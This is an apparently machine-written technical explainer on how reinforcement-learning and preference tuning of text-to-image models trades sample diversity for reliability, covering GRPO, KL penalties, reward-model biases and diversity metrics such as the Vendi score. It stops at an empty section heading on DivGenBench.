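# Balancing stability against diversity when tuning image generators on human feedback

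## The choice between a reliable model and a varied one

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces an image from a written prompt and random noise. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned images, then tune it on a much smaller set of judgements about which images people prefer or which ones match the prompt. This tuning, called post-training, makes the model more reliable but usually makes its images more alike. Developers end up with several checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training) and have to choose between one that seldom fails but produces similar images and one that produces more varied images but fails more often.

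Tuning the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning made its images more accurate but less varied. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned it to draw the right objects in the right number, colour and place. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) gave the original and tuned versions the same 553 prompts, with the same 32 starting noises for each prompt. An object detector judged 51% of the original's images correct, compared with 91% of the tuned version's. Zhang and Liu also generated eight images per prompt for 200 prompts and measured how far apart they lay in the feature space of a vision network. The average distance was 0.36 for the original and 0.24 for the tuned version.

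Tuning raised correctness by 40 percentage points and reduced variety by a third. Part of that reduction is harmless, because the measure of variety also counts differences caused by errors, such as when one picture includes the couch and another leaves it out. The detector that scored the images also supplied the reward in training, so the results may overstate the tuned model's correctness.

Some developers rate their own checkpoints along the same line. On Tongyi-MAI's *Z-Image* model card, the Alibaba group gives its Z-Image model "high" diversity and "high" visual quality, and the faster Z-Image-Turbo "low" diversity and "very high" quality. An earlier table from Tongyi-MAI has three checkpoints:

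| Checkpoint | Training after pretraining | Visual quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Omni-Base | none | medium | high |
| Z-Image | supervised fine-tuning | high | medium |
| Z-Image-Turbo | supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation | very high | low |

These are loose labels rather than measurements. The middle model is "medium" in one place and "high" in the other, though the order of the models is the same in both.

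The best-known illustration comes from Krea, which sells image-generation tools. In AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026), Sangwu Lee, who helped train the Krea 2 model, showed a slide of results for the prompt "burning skull". The top row held four Krea 2 images that differed widely. The four images below, from a system the slide labels ChatGPT 2, were all orange skulls in much the same composition. Lee said the orange skulls were all fine but complained that there was "barely any diversity" among them. According to Lee, the big laboratories have deliberately narrowed the range of images their models produce, because the safest way to render a person is to "render the most boring average person that exists" and put them in the centre of the frame.

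This is a developer's judgement of competitors, based on one prompt, which Lee picked, and four images from each side. It may not be a comparison of two image models, because commercial systems often rewrite a short prompt into a long one before the image model receives it, as Krea's own product does. A rewriter that always adds the same details would lead the model to produce the same skull four times.

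Lee's account of who wants which model is more useful. Someone ordering a poster or a birthday card has a specific result in mind, and Lee called the reliable systems an "excellent solution" for that, even if each image takes a minute or two. A creative studio often does not know yet what it wants, so it needs many different attempts quickly and can tolerate a few bad ones.

How much a user gives up by keeping the untuned model depends on the prompt and on how many images they look at. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared the same two SD3.5-M models on 398 new prompts, with human labels on every prompt. When the prompt doesn't specify a position, a person who looks through up to three images from the original model finds a correct one as often as a single image from the tuned model is correct. When it does, eight images from the original include a correct one for only 52% of prompts,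 while a single tuned image is correct for 92%. A studio that reviews many candidates therefore gives up fairly little by keeping the untuned model, unless its briefs depend on where objects are placed, but a customer who looks at only one image gives up a lot.

### How a seed becomes an image

In diffusion training, a program adds noise to a real image and the network learns to take it away. Flow matching, the variant behind most recent generators, draws a straight line between the two ends. Let x₀ be a real image and x₁ a sample of pure noise. A partly noised image at time t, between 0 and 1, is

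xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

and the network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, the direction from image to noise. (Some papers number the ends the other way round, with x₀ as the noise.) To generate, the sampler draws fresh noise, starts at t = 1, and follows the predicted velocity backwards in a few dozen small steps until it reaches a clean image at t = 0. Most systems do all this on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

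The seed is the random noise from which the generator starts. With the usual sampler, nothing else is random, so the same prompt and seed always give the same image. The variety of images for a fixed prompt therefore depends on how the model maps seeds to images. Training doesn't change the noise, but it can change the mapping so that many different seeds produce nearly the same image.

### The stages of training

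*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a typical training sequence. Pretraining first teaches the model about objects, styles and words, using a dataset that starts in the billions of images and resolutions that rise from 256 to 1,024 pixels. Midtraining continues on sources that the team picks for quality and coverage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then uses a small, hand-curated set of highly aesthetic images. Preference optimization follows, training on pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected by people or another judge. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate scoring model. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates images, receives scores for them, and shifts towards what scored well. Distillation, an optional final stage, trains a student model to produce in a few steps what its teacher produces in many.

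A model's output starts to narrow well before anyone collects preferences. The *Z-Image* technical report (2025) describes the purpose of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as moving the model "from a diversity-maximizing regime to a quality-maximizing operating point". Pretraining leaves a wide and uneven distribution, and SFT discards its low-quality parts. The team rebalances concepts during this stage so that rare ones survive, but this doesn't necessarily keep the images for any one prompt varied.

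Projects also order the stages differently. Z-Image's developers first distil the model, cutting network evaluations per image from about 100 to 8, and then apply DPO and reinforcement learning.

This makes many public pairs of checkpoints hard to interpret. Krea released Raw, which it calls "diverse and highly malleable", and Turbo, which is meant for fast, high-quality images. But Turbo has gone through both post-training and distillation, and Krea advises against using Raw to generate images. Finding that Turbo's images are less varied than Raw's would therefore reveal little about preference tuning. Z-Image-Turbo has the same problem. The SD3.5-M pair is easier to interpret because the two models differ only by reinforcement learning, although the reward was a rule about objects, not a human preference.

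### From human choices to a training step

People are poor at giving images absolute scores and much better at saying which of two they prefer. A reward model turns such choices into a score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer image A to image B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In a Bradley-Terry model, two images with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an image that scores 1 point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scoring network until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. Lee and colleagues built Krea 2's aesthetic reward this way. They also tried a vision-language model that takes both images as input at once, but chose Bradley-Terry because it offered a better balance of quality and cost when scoring images in bulk. They use separate rewards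 for following the prompt, rendering text, and avoiding artifacts such as extra fingers.

The usual method for training on these scores is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which was developed for language models. Liu and colleagues were the first to apply it to flow-matching image models, in 2025, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers since then.

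One step goes as follows. The model generates a group of images for a single prompt. During training the sampler injects a little extra noise at every denoising step, for two reasons: the group has to contain different attempts, and the method needs a probability for each path from noise to image. The reward model scores the finished images. Each image i then receives an advantage, its score relative to the rest of the group:

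Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose the prompt is "burning skull" and the group has four images. The scores below are invented but roughly follow the scale of PickScore, a public reward model on which SD3.5-M averages about 22.

| Image | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | +1.41 |
| B | 22 | 0 |
| C | 22 | 0 |
| D | 21 | −1.41 |

The mean score is 22 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The update makes the denoising steps that led to A more probable and those that led to D less probable. B and C don't push the probabilities in either direction. A clipping rule limits how much each update can change these probabilities, and a KL penalty usually discourages the model from moving away from a frozen reference copy.

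Only an image's score relative to the rest of its group matters. Four images scoring 13, 12, 12 and 11 would produce the same advantages, so the method finds a best image even in a bad group. Four images with identical scores would produce no update, so Lee and colleagues remove prompts whose images all score about the same. Real groups are larger. Training for the released SD3.5-M checkpoints used 24 images per prompt, each generated in 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40 to save computing time.

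### Guidance and adapters

Two further devices turn up in almost every comparison of checkpoints. The first is classifier-free guidance, a setting at generation time. At each step the network predicts a velocity twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

v = v_without + w (v_with − v_without)

At w = 1 the formula returns the plain prompted prediction. Common settings run from about 3 to 7.5. (Scales vary between programs; in Krea's script, 0 switches guidance off.)

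Raising guidance makes a model follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety, with no change to the weights. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested one model at three guidance strengths. They scored how evenly its images spread over attributes such as colour when the prompt left them open, and how reliably it produced an attribute on request. Raising guidance from 2.0 to 7.5 lowered the first score from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised the second from 0.261 to 0.315. Comparing one checkpoint at 3.5 with another at 7.5 therefore partly measures the difference in guidance. Tuning can also change how much guidance a model needs. Lee and colleagues ran their whole reinforcement learning stage without guidance and found that unguided images quickly came much closer to guided ones.

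The second device is the LoRA adapter. A team freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of new ones, which each affected layer adds to its own. The new weights form a small file that anyone can attach, remove, or apply at half strength. The tuned version of SD3.5-M is a LoRA adapter, and Krea recommends training adapters on Raw and running them on Turbo.

### Two meanings of stability

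"Stable" can refer to a model's output or to its training, and it is easy to have one kind of stability without the other. Product managers who ask for a stable model usually want reliability, meaning that a single image is acceptable most of the time, with the right content, no malformed parts and decent quality. Engineers who call a run stable are describing training stability, meaning that the run keeps improving without diverging or accumulating artifacts.

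While designing Krea 2, Lee and colleagues added a gating mechanism to the network's attention layers. It made training more stable, with steadier loss and gradient curves, but did not significantly improve performance. Zhang and Liu trained a small adapter on 14,000 images. Its score on 322 prompts that were not in its training data rose from 0.51 to 0.56, so nearly half of its images were still wrong.

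Lee and colleagues report that preference optimization tended to pull their model away from its pretraining distribution, and that fine-grained artifacts appeared late in training as a result. This is a training failure, and a team that had saved checkpoints might still find a reliable one from before the artifacts appeared.

Neither kind of stability ensures that a model's outputs stay varied. Liu and colleagues tuned SD3.5-M on PickScore without a KL penalty. The score rose from 21.72 to 23.41, slightly higher than with the penalty, and their automatic measures of image quality did not fall. But the outputs converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures, a problem that neither the reward curve nor the quality metrics showed.

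### Two meanings of diversity

Within-prompt diversity is how much the images differ when the same prompt is run with many seeds. The burning skulls test this. Range is how many styles, faces, layouts and tones the model can produce when different prompts call for them. A row of similar orange skulls is no evidence about range, since the same model might draw a good woodcut or neon skull if prompted for one.

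Teotia and colleagues based their two scores on roughly this distinction between what a model does by default and what it can do on request. LDM2.1, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly drew refrigerators in a narrow set of colours when the prompt gave no colour, but it could draw one in a particular colour when asked. All the models they tested drew wooden tables by default, and some could draw a glass one on request.

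A model can also produce a variation unprompted but struggle to produce it on request. One larger model, LDM3.5L, generated birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled to do so when the prompt asked for them. A smaller model had the same problem with full refrigerators. Other variations are missing altogether, as convertible cars were from the smaller model's output, though the larger models drew them without trouble.

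Across the four models in the study, the larger ones tended to be less varied by default but better at producing variety on request, although the largest, FLUX.1-dev, was the least varied by default and only second best on request. The default score also differs somewhat from within-prompt diversity. It checks named attributes such as colour and material, so a model could score well by drawing refrigerators in six colours, all from the same angle in the same kitchen.

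For someone choosing a checkpoint, the two losses call for different responses. If a tuned model has kept its range and lost only its default variety, a more specific prompt recovers the missing images, but the user has to know what to ask for. The card buyer does, but the studio, on Lee's description, often does not, so it suffers from the loss of default variety even when the range is intact. If the range is gone, rewording the prompt will not help either of them.

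## Why tuning on rewards makes images more alike

Reinforcement learning raises the average score of a model's images, and that average doesn't measure variety. Suppose a reward model scores an orange skull 23 and a woodcut skull 22. A generator that draws each half the time averages 22.5, while one that draws only the orange skull averages 23. The second generator is better by the training objective, even if most people would be happy with either skull.

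### The objective has a single best image

The standard remedy is the KL penalty. For one prompt, training then maximizes

average score − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's distribution of images has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The distribution that maximizes this quantity has a known form, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, use to explain the loss of diversity:

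p*(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

Here p_ref(x) is the reference model's probability of drawing image x, r(x) is the image's score, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each image keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the reference model draws the two skulls equally often, their one-point gap has these effects:

| β | Orange skulls for each woodcut skull |
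|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 55 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 |

As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring image. (The values of β in the table aren't comparable to those in training code, which rescales the scores and computes the penalty at each denoising step.)

This result assumes that only one image has the highest score. If a thousand images share the highest score, a model tuned without a penalty gets the same reward whether it produces one of them or all of them. With a penalty, the exponential factor is the same for every tied image, so their probabilities relative to one another stay the same as in the reference model.

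A similar result holds for whole kinds of image, such as close-ups or night scenes. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, write w for the share of a model's images that belong to one kind, and describe its change during training as

dw/dt = w × (average score of this kind − average score of all images)

The share of any kind of image that scores above the overall average grows, and the shares of the others shrink. With two kinds, the ratio of the higher-scoring kind's share to the other's grows exponentially, at a rate set by the gap between their scores. Only the best-scoring kind is left in the end, though this takes longer when the gap is smaller.

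The penalty also works less well once a kind of image becomes rare. Training estimates the penalty's gradient from images the current model draws. Once the model stops drawing woodcut skulls, no woodcuts appear in the group, so the update doesn't push the model to bring them back. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that imperfect rewards are not the only cause of the collapse. A better reward model would change which image scores highest, but as long as it scores images one at a time, the objective still favours that image over a varied set.

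### An update pulls neighbouring seeds together

Training would end at the optimum if it ran to completion, but it also reduces variety along the way, because a flow model can't control its own randomness. Zhang and Liu point out that each denoising step in training draws from a bell curve whose width is fixed in advance, so the network sets only the centre. A language model can learn to spread probability over more words when that raises its reward, but a flow model that fails on every attempt at a prompt can't learn to search more widely. It can still learn to change which image each seed produces.

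In the group of four skulls where image A scored best, the update changes the predicted velocities along A's path to make that path more probable. Because the network is a smooth function, the velocities also change for similar seeds, which pass through similar half-finished images. Some of those seeds now produce A instead of their own images. Over many updates, more and more seeds produce the same few images. In the limit, every seed leads to one of the best images in its group, which Zhang and Liu call "best-of-G selection compiled into the weights", where G is the size of the group.

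Much of the variety among images depends on the first few denoising steps. *DiverseGRPO* generated sets of images that shared their first steps and then diverged, and measured how similar the results were. The more steps the images shared, the more alike they were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in diversity. Those steps settle the overall structure of the picture, while later ones mostly refine it. An update that makes different seeds converge during the early steps therefore gives their images the same composition as well as similar details.

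Zhang and Liu tested the predictions of their account but did not measure the gradients directly. One is that images generated from the same prompt should become less diverse wherever single-image accuracy rises.

### What one training run did to six skills

The study compares SD3.5-M with its Flow-GRPO version, skill by skill. It uses 553 prompts from the GenEval benchmark, none of which appeared in training. The detector counts an image as correct only if it meets every part of the prompt, including the exact number of each object requested.

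For each skill, Zhang and Liu asked how many images the original model must draw to be as likely to get at least one right as the tuned model is with a single image. They also measured the share of prompts for which each model drew at least one correct image in 32 attempts.

| Skill | Original, one image | Tuned, one image | Original images needed to match | Original, 32 images | Tuned, 32 images |
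|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 10 | 99% | 99% |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 8 | 99% | 100% |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 5 | 96% | 97% |
| Colours on two objects | 37% | 79% | 8 | 90% | 98% |
| Position | 16% | 94% | more than 32 | 69% | 100% |

Zhang and Liu call a gain *sharpening* when 32 or fewer images from the original model match one image from the tuned model, and the 32-image success rate rises by no more than two points. In that case, the tuned model produces more often what the original could already produce. By this rule, training sharpened the first four skills. A gain is *unlocking* when even 32 images from the original model can't match one from the tuned model, as happened with position. Putting the right colours on two objects was a mixture of both.

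Tuning unlocked ordinary-looking prompts such as "a dog right of a tie", for which the original model mostly drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of the original's 32 images but the requested arrangement in none. The original failed all 32 attempts on 31 position prompts, which the tuned model got right 93% of the time. Even with 128 attempts per prompt, the original produced at least one correct image for 89% of the position prompts, compared with 94% for the tuned model with one attempt.

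If an update can only favour images that are already in the group, it is not obvious how the model learned arrangements it never drew. Zhang and Liu's answer is that all prompts share one set of weights. The original model tends to ignore words like "left of" whatever the objects are, so its occasional successes on some prompts teach it something that carries over to the rest. A mistake specific to one word gets no such help. The tuned model still draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector files under teddy bears. (A version trained without the KL penalty draws the animal, but gives every picture the same pale background.)

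Sharpening also comes before new skills. Zhang and Liu trained a small adapter on position prompts alone, leaving 20 of the 80 kinds of object out of the training prompts. After 26,000 images, the adapter helped only as much as giving the original model one or two extra attempts, and it still almost always failed on prompts the original model had never solved. After 78,000 images, it solved those prompts 45% of the time when it had trained on both objects, but only 14% when it had trained on neither. This was a single run on one GPU, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but the result is a reason not to treat an early rise in reward as evidence of a new skill.

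The distinction matters when deciding whether to accept the loss of diversity. Letting the detector pick the best of eight images from the original model recovered 90% of the gain on the five skills other than position, but only 41% on position. Generating eight images also takes eight times as much computation as generating one.

Diversity still fell with unlocking. The average distance between images of the same prompt, measured with the vision network DINOv2, fell on every skill, as the folding account predicts. It fell most on position, from 0.39 to 0.22. The tuned model learned to arrange the two objects, but it puts them side by side or one above the other on a plain background, in nearly the same composition for every seed.

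### The fall is not just a fall in errors

The overall DINOv2 distance fell from 0.36 to 0.24, partly because the tuned model makes fewer errors. To find out how much errors matter, Zhang and Liu measured only the correct images, on the 127 prompts for which both models had at least three correct images out of eight. The distance still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, a drop of 29% compared with 33% for all images, so having fewer errors explains only a small part of the drop. For counting prompts, the distance among correct images fell from 0.34 to 0.20, although only eight prompts qualified. Errors seem to matter a good deal only for position, where excluding incorrect images reduces the drop from 43% to 31%. That result rests on just seven prompts, because the original model so rarely gets three images right.

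Every correct image earns the same top reward in this task, so these are the tied images from the formula above, and at the optimum they should keep their original proportions. If training had only moved probability from wrong images to correct ones, the correct images would have stayed about as varied as before, at around 0.34. The objective does not explain the drop below that, so the folding of seeds is the most likely cause.

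Two things complicate this reading. Individual images can get the same score even when one kind of image scores higher on average than another. If a plain background with two separate objects passes the detector nearly every time, and a cluttered kitchen passes only when everything goes well, the plain kind has the higher average score and will spread. The model may then have lost some variety by becoming more reliable. The detector also doesn't measure most aspects of quality. It can count a couch with a melted armrest as correct, and losing that sort of variety does no harm. No people judged the images, and the study covers one base model and one training method.

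### Reward models have biases of their own

The reward in that study was a rule about objects and did not score style, but reward models trained on human choices have stylistic biases, and optimization amplifies them.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HPS-v2.1, a widely used scorer. HPS-v2.1 uses a network fine-tuned on human preferences to compare numerical representations of the image and the prompt. Given a prompt for a minimalist picture, a generator produced an oily, over-rendered one, which HPS-v2.1 rated high even though a person rated it low. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image lowered the image's score, which suggests that the scorer rewards gloss unless the prompt clearly rules it out.

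Generators tuned on such scores tend towards smooth, glossy and often overexposed images. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons, prompts that asked for different faces, styles, layouts and lighting produced very similar images. This fits Zhang and Liu's account of shared weights. A bias that raises scores on nearly every prompt pushes the weights in the same direction each time, so it can spread to prompts where it is unwanted, just as the meaning of "left of" spread to new pairs of objects.

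Other scorers have similar problems. In a post quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea reported that LAION Aesthetics, which developers often use to select training images, is highly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. Filtering training data with this scorer narrows the model before reward tuning starts. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model*, a summary of Krea's work, adds that many popular scorers are built on older, low-resolution vision networks and are poor at ranking images from today's stronger generators.

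Chen and colleagues were proposing a corrected reward, and Krea was promoting a model with a different look, so both had reason to stress these faults. Neither source shows how much diversity would still be lost with an unbiased scorer. The biases explain why so many tuned models drift towards the same glossy look, which wouldn't follow just from each model producing similar images from different seeds.

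### A preference between two images is not a preference for a whole set

Even a reward model that predicted human choices perfectly would not capture what mix of images people want, because annotators only choose between two images at a time. Many people will pick the brighter or more detailed image, but that doesn't mean they want every image to be bright and detailed.

Suppose that people choose the detailed image over the plain one 60% of the time, whatever the subject. In a Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward gap of 0.41 points. If the reference model draws both kinds equally often, the formula for the optimum gives 60% detailed images at β = 1, which happens to match the votes. It gives 98% at β = 0.1 and 100% with no penalty. With no penalty, the model never draws plain images, although they received 40% of the votes, and even the people who voted with the majority may not like the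 result.

Combining the choices of people with different tastes can also give the highest score to a picture that no group likes best. For example, one group of annotators might give a stark photograph 3 points, a lush painting 0, and a pleasant picture somewhere between them 2. A second group of the same size might give the painting 3, the photograph 0 and the in-between picture 2. If everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the in-between picture wins 57% of its comparisons against each of the other two, so it gets the highest score in the pooled data.

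Krea reports a similar effect in practice. According to the summary of its work, mixing different aesthetic preferences produced bland compromises, with simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures. Krea instead chose one artistic direction and trained towards it, which avoids the compromise but doesn't make the model more varied.

### How much of the narrowing is intended

Krea's choice reflects the view that post-training is meant to reduce diversity. The same summary describes pretraining as "all about mode coverage" and post-training as "all about mode collapsing". A pretrained model has learned many styles and subjects but can't reliably produce a good picture. *FLUX 1 Krea*, another account of the work, explains that mode collapse "comes in handy" here because it biases the model towards the part of its range that the developers want. Krea tuned FLUX.1 Krea this way from a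 raw model supplied by Black Forest Labs, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes the result as an "opinionated" model.

Some loss of variety may be desirable, because a model that reproduced the full variety of its training data would also reproduce the bad photographs and careless drawings. *krea2 turbo sda* is an adapter that makes Krea 2 Turbo's images more varied from seed to seed. According to its model card, the added diversity makes the model less stable and may bring back problems with limbs. Turbo was also distilled, so this isn't evidence about preference tuning alone, but it shows that variety and errors can return together.

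Yet Krea also treats some kinds of collapse as failures. In his AI Engineer talk, Sangwu Lee criticized the large laboratories for collapsing their models, but he also said that preference optimization is where Krea's own team gets "more opinionated". The two positions are compatible if he objects to what the laboratories collapsed towards, and how far. When Lee and colleagues trained the language model that expands Krea 2's prompts, they found that such a model can settle on one safe style that scores well but that nobody chose. They treated this as a fault and added a reward for variety, which they had to keep on throughout training because the outputs quickly became less varied once its weight was too small.

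A team can apply the same test to its own model by asking whether the images that disappeared would have met its standard. Images with malformed hands or missing couches would not, and the tuning was meant to remove them. A developer who deliberately gives up glossy portraits for grainy film photography also gets the intended result. But if the gloss comes from a scorer that nobody examined, the narrowing follows a preference that no one on the team holds.

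The correct images that the model stopped producing in Zhang and Liu's study met the only standard used in training, so their loss was a side effect. It is less clear whether the loss was avoidable, because the detector may have passed plain compositions more consistently. If so, some of the sameness helped the model reach 91%.

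## Measuring diversity and reliability before changing anything

A team can only find out which images tuning removed if it measured the model beforehand. Most of the scores below mean little without a baseline, so the team has to run the same test on the base model and every later checkpoint.

### One test for every checkpoint

The test needs a few hundred prompts not used in training. Zhang and Liu used 200 prompts to measure diversity, which at eight seeds each would come to 1,600 images per checkpoint. A useful set includes loose prompts such as "burning skull", prompts that name a style or an arrangement, and real user briefs. The loose prompts matter because detailed ones leave little room for variation. For this reason, *Composing People Together* (2026), which tests pictures of people interacting, excludes its most detailed prompts from its diversity scores.

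Some subjects should appear only in the test, because removing exact copies of training prompts is not enough. In Zhang and Liu's run on position prompts, the adapter reached 53% accuracy both on prompts it had trained on and on new prompts about the same objects, but only 40% on prompts where both objects were new.

Every checkpoint should use the same seeds, resolution, sampler, number of steps and guidance. The number of steps may matter little, since going from 25 to 40 changed the original SD3.5-M's accuracy by two points. Guidance matters more because it changes diversity directly and because tuning can change how much guidance a model needs. A second test at each checkpoint's recommended settings is worthwhile, and it is the only fair way to test a distilled model built for a few steps. If the product rewrites prompts, the rewriter should be off when testing the weights and on when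 testing the product.

A team should not judge a model by the reward used to train it. Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on the HPS-v2.1 reward, and its HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.367. Its scores on two other automatic scorers, ImageReward and Q-Align, also rose slightly, but its score on GenEval, the object benchmark, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. A second preference scorer may favor the same images as the first, so a team needs at least one measure of a different kind. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) uses PickScore as a held-out check on images optimized for HPSv2, which is better than no check, but PickScore is also a preference scorer and may favor the same images.

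Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, saw a similar gap when they trained a model to draw people of more varied appearance. They rewarded whole sets of images and tried different set sizes. Beyond five images per set, the reward score kept rising, but the scores from two classifiers not used in training levelled off.

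Each difference between checkpoints also needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. This means drawing prompts at random from the list, with repeats, until the new list is as long as the original, then recomputing the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The draw has to pick prompts rather than images because images of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. With 553 prompts, Zhang and Liu's intervals were about ±3 points for the original model and ±1 for the tuned one. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, which matters when comparing training methods but not when choosing between two saved checkpoints.

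### Mean pairwise distance

The simplest measure of within-prompt diversity is the average distance between images of the same prompt. A vision network turns each image i into a list of numbers eᵢ, called an embedding, and the score is

D = average over all pairs of (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

where the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. What counts as a difference depends on the network. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it responds mostly to subject matter and can miss a change of composition. DINOv2 learned from images alone and picks up more of their structure. DreamSim's training used people's judgements about which of two images looks more like a third. Scores from different networks are not comparable.

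The average distance is a poor measure of how many kinds of image a model produces. If a model produces m completely different kinds equally often, D approaches 1 − 1/m in a large sample. Going from one kind to two raises D from 0 to 0.5, but going from four to eight raises it only from 0.75 to 0.875. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures on text in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. Several were better than mean pairwise distance at detecting increases in the number of categories, the evenness of the spread across them, and the differences between them. The ranking may not be the same for images.

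### Recall

Recall compares generated images with a reference set of real ones. Around each generated image, the method draws a ball in embedding space that reaches to its k-th nearest generated neighbour, with k often set to 3 or 5. Then

recall = real images inside at least one ball / all real images

A single unusual generated image can inflate recall. Because it lies far from the other generated images, its ball is huge and may take in many real images that look nothing like it. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) showed that precision and recall are not robust to such outliers and can fail to show that two identical distributions match. They proposed coverage, which draws the balls around the real images instead and counts how many contain a generated image.

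Both measures require a reference set, and a prompt such as "burning skull" has no obvious one. The reference set also determines which kinds of variety count. If it is full of stock photographs that the team wants the model to stop imitating, a fall in recall is desirable. Recall is therefore more useful for checking range across a whole prompt set than for comparing eight seeds of one prompt.

### The Vendi score

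Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure that ecologists use to count species. Put the similarity between every pair of n images into an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide the table by n. Its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1, and

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of different images. It is 1 when all the images are the same and n when they have nothing in common. Doubling the number of equally common, completely different kinds of image doubles the score.

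If every pair among four images has the same similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + 3s)/4 and the other three are each (1 − s)/4. At s = 0.9, the first is 0.925 and the others are each 0.025. The sum in the exponent is then 0.35, and exp(0.35) is about 1.4, so the four images are equivalent to about 1.4 distinct images. At s = 0.5, the first eigenvalue is 0.625, the others are each 0.125, and the score is about 2.9.

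| Similarity of every pair | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |

The Vendi score's maximum is the number of images, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size. The score also can't detect differences that the embedding doesn't capture. It may add little information beyond the mean distance. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) reports a correlation of magnitude 0.98 between the two across all model variants, though on a narrow class of images. A fall in both scores is hardly stronger evidence than a fall in one.

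### Broken images count as variety

Neither formula contains a term for quality, so anything that makes images differ raises the score, including visual noise, extra limbs and missing objects. A model that fails a quarter of the time can therefore look much more diverse than one that doesn't. Suppose a model produces three good images of skulls, with similarities of 0.9 to one another, and a malformed fourth image with a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. The mean distance is 0.4, four times what it would be with a fourth good skull, and the Vendi score is 2.1 instead of 1.4.

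Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) combines the two by multiplying the Vendi score by the average quality of the images. But this can still rank a set with a broken image above a set of good ones. If a good image has quality 1 and a broken one has quality 0, the set with the mess scores 2.1 × 0.75, or about 1.6, while the four good skulls score 1.4.

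It is safer to discard unacceptable images first and then measure the same number of remaining images from each checkpoint. The three good skulls have a mean distance of 0.1, as they should. In Zhang and Liu's comparison, this check showed that errors explained only a small part of the fall in DINOv2 distance from 0.36 to 0.24.

The drawback is that hard prompts drop out, as most of the position prompts did in that comparison. A model that succeeds 16% of the time needs about 19 seeds, on average, to produce three correct images, so a team that cares about hard prompts has to generate more than eight images for each.

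### How far to trust a diversity score

*Position* (2025) tested fidelity and diversity metrics with simple sanity checks, and every metric failed many of them. It is more practical to ask whether the scores agree with human judgments, though people also need help making those judgments.

Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, showed annotators pairs of image sets for which the researchers already knew the right answer. With four images per set, annotators were right for 30% of the pairs when asked only which set was more diverse, and for 82.5% when the question named an attribute, such as the material of a chair. With eight images per set, accuracy was only 53% when the question named the attribute, but rose to 78% when annotators were also asked to count the attribute's different values first.

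The researchers then compared five image generators. The Vendi score matched the annotators' choice of set about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to about 80% on pairs where the annotators' counts differed by more than four. So a small difference in Vendi score on one prompt is weak evidence. Across the whole prompt set, the scores did better and never reversed a human ranking of two models, although they sometimes differed where people found no difference.

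If a team cares about particular attributes, people can count them directly, but they may miss rare ones if they look at too few images. A kind of image that a model draws 1% of the time has an 8% chance of appearing among eight images, since 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.08. Onoda and colleagues calculated that even if a generator drew ten categories equally often, all ten would appear in only 7% of 16-image batches. A category missing from a single batch therefore doesn't prove collapse.

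### Measuring range with DivGenBench

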